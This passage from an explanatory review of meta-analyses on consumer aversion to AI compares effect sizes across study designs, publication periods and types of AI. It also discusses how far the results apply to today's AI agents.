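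None of the differences is significant, and two go in the wrong direction, with field studies and richer materials showing slightly more aversion. A measure that combined all four features could still show a trend too weak to see in each one separately, but on these figures that trend would have to come from incentives and measured behaviour.

The lack of a significant difference between field and other settings does not prove that the aversion is equally strong in the field. Only 21 of the 440 effects come from field settings, so the true average there could be anywhere from about 0.3 lower than elsewhere to about 0.2 higher, and an increase of 0.2 would be enough to eliminate the aversion. Li and colleagues had only seven effects from real-world settings.

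The average effect does seem to depend on whether the same participants responded to both the AI and the human. It was −0.38 when they did and −0.19 when each participant saw only one (p = 0.04). The difference could come partly from participants comparing the two, and partly from the way some researchers calculate d when participants see both. Li and colleagues found no difference between the designs after adjusting for other features, so this result needs some caution too.

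### Change over time

Aversion was weaker in the most recent studies. Zehnle and colleagues divided the effects by year of publication.

| Response | Before 2010 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Intentions and behaviour | −0.71 | no estimate | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| All responses | −0.33 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.12 |

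Judgements changed the most. By the last period, people rated AI about as highly as humans on qualities such as competence, but still felt somewhat negative about it. This suggests that better performance alone will not remove the aversion.

The output labels the last period 2020–2025, but the newest publications in the data are from 2023. Esade's article describes resistance as falling steadily, especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. However, the averages for all responses became more negative between the first two periods, although the first contains only 14 effects. The last period also combines studies from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many of those published in 2022 and 2023 must have collected their data before the release, so ChatGPT cannot have caused much of the change.

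Researchers may also have changed what they study. If recent experiments more often involve AI that only advises, or AI that people already think is capable, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. Li and colleagues adjusted for these features and still found that d rose by 0.02 a year. At that rate, their average of −0.15 would take seven or eight years to reach zero. Gelbrich and colleagues found a decline in aversion to chatbots and algorithms but not to robots.

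The newest data show no sign of a sudden shift in customers' attitudes to AI. Miederer and colleagues extended Gelbrich and colleagues' data, which ended in June 2023, with studies published up to November 2025. The correlation for perceived competence was −0.135 in the older data and −0.133 in the extended data. For perceived warmth it went from −0.227 to −0.251, and for intentions towards the company from −0.120 to −0.134. Small changes mean little, because the two teams adjusted their figures differently and most of the extended data comes from the older dataset. But if customers had become much keener on AI after 2023, the added studies should have moved the average correlations towards zero.

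### How far the results apply to today's AI

Most of the AI in these experiments was far simpler than what consumers use now. The newest article in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues is from 2022, and many of the studies it covers tested forecasting models, automated screening of job applicants or news stories that software assembled from data. Agents that book travel or write software on their own came later, as did the newest field evidence, such as the experiment with voice chatbots for truck drivers.

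The averages are therefore poor estimates of how people respond to current products. The features that predicted the response are more likely to apply to them, because they depend on how people see a task and not on a particular technology. Two of these features have opposite effects for AI agents. In the regression by Li and colleagues, d is 0.475 higher when people think the AI is more capable than a human, and 0.335 lower when it acts instead of advising. Together, these estimates imply that d would be 0.14 higher for an agent that acts and is considered more capable than a human than for an adviser that isn't considered more capable.

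This sum is reliable only if the two effects add up, which nobody has tested for agents that spend a customer's money, and if people still think the agent is superior after they have seen it make mistakes. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, reports that people sometimes reject AI that would help them because they can't see how it works or fear for their autonomy, but that they also rely too much on systems that perform badly.

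The experiments also leave out much of why people use AI. Using the AI had an explicit cost in only 8 of the 287 comparisons that Li and colleagues collected, and every comparison set the AI against a human who could do the same job. Outside the laboratory, the human may be far more expensive, unavailable for months, or not exist at all. Someone who would rate a human adviser slightly higher can then still sensibly choose the AI, and a d of −0.21 doesn't measure how much cheaper or faster the AI has to be before she does.
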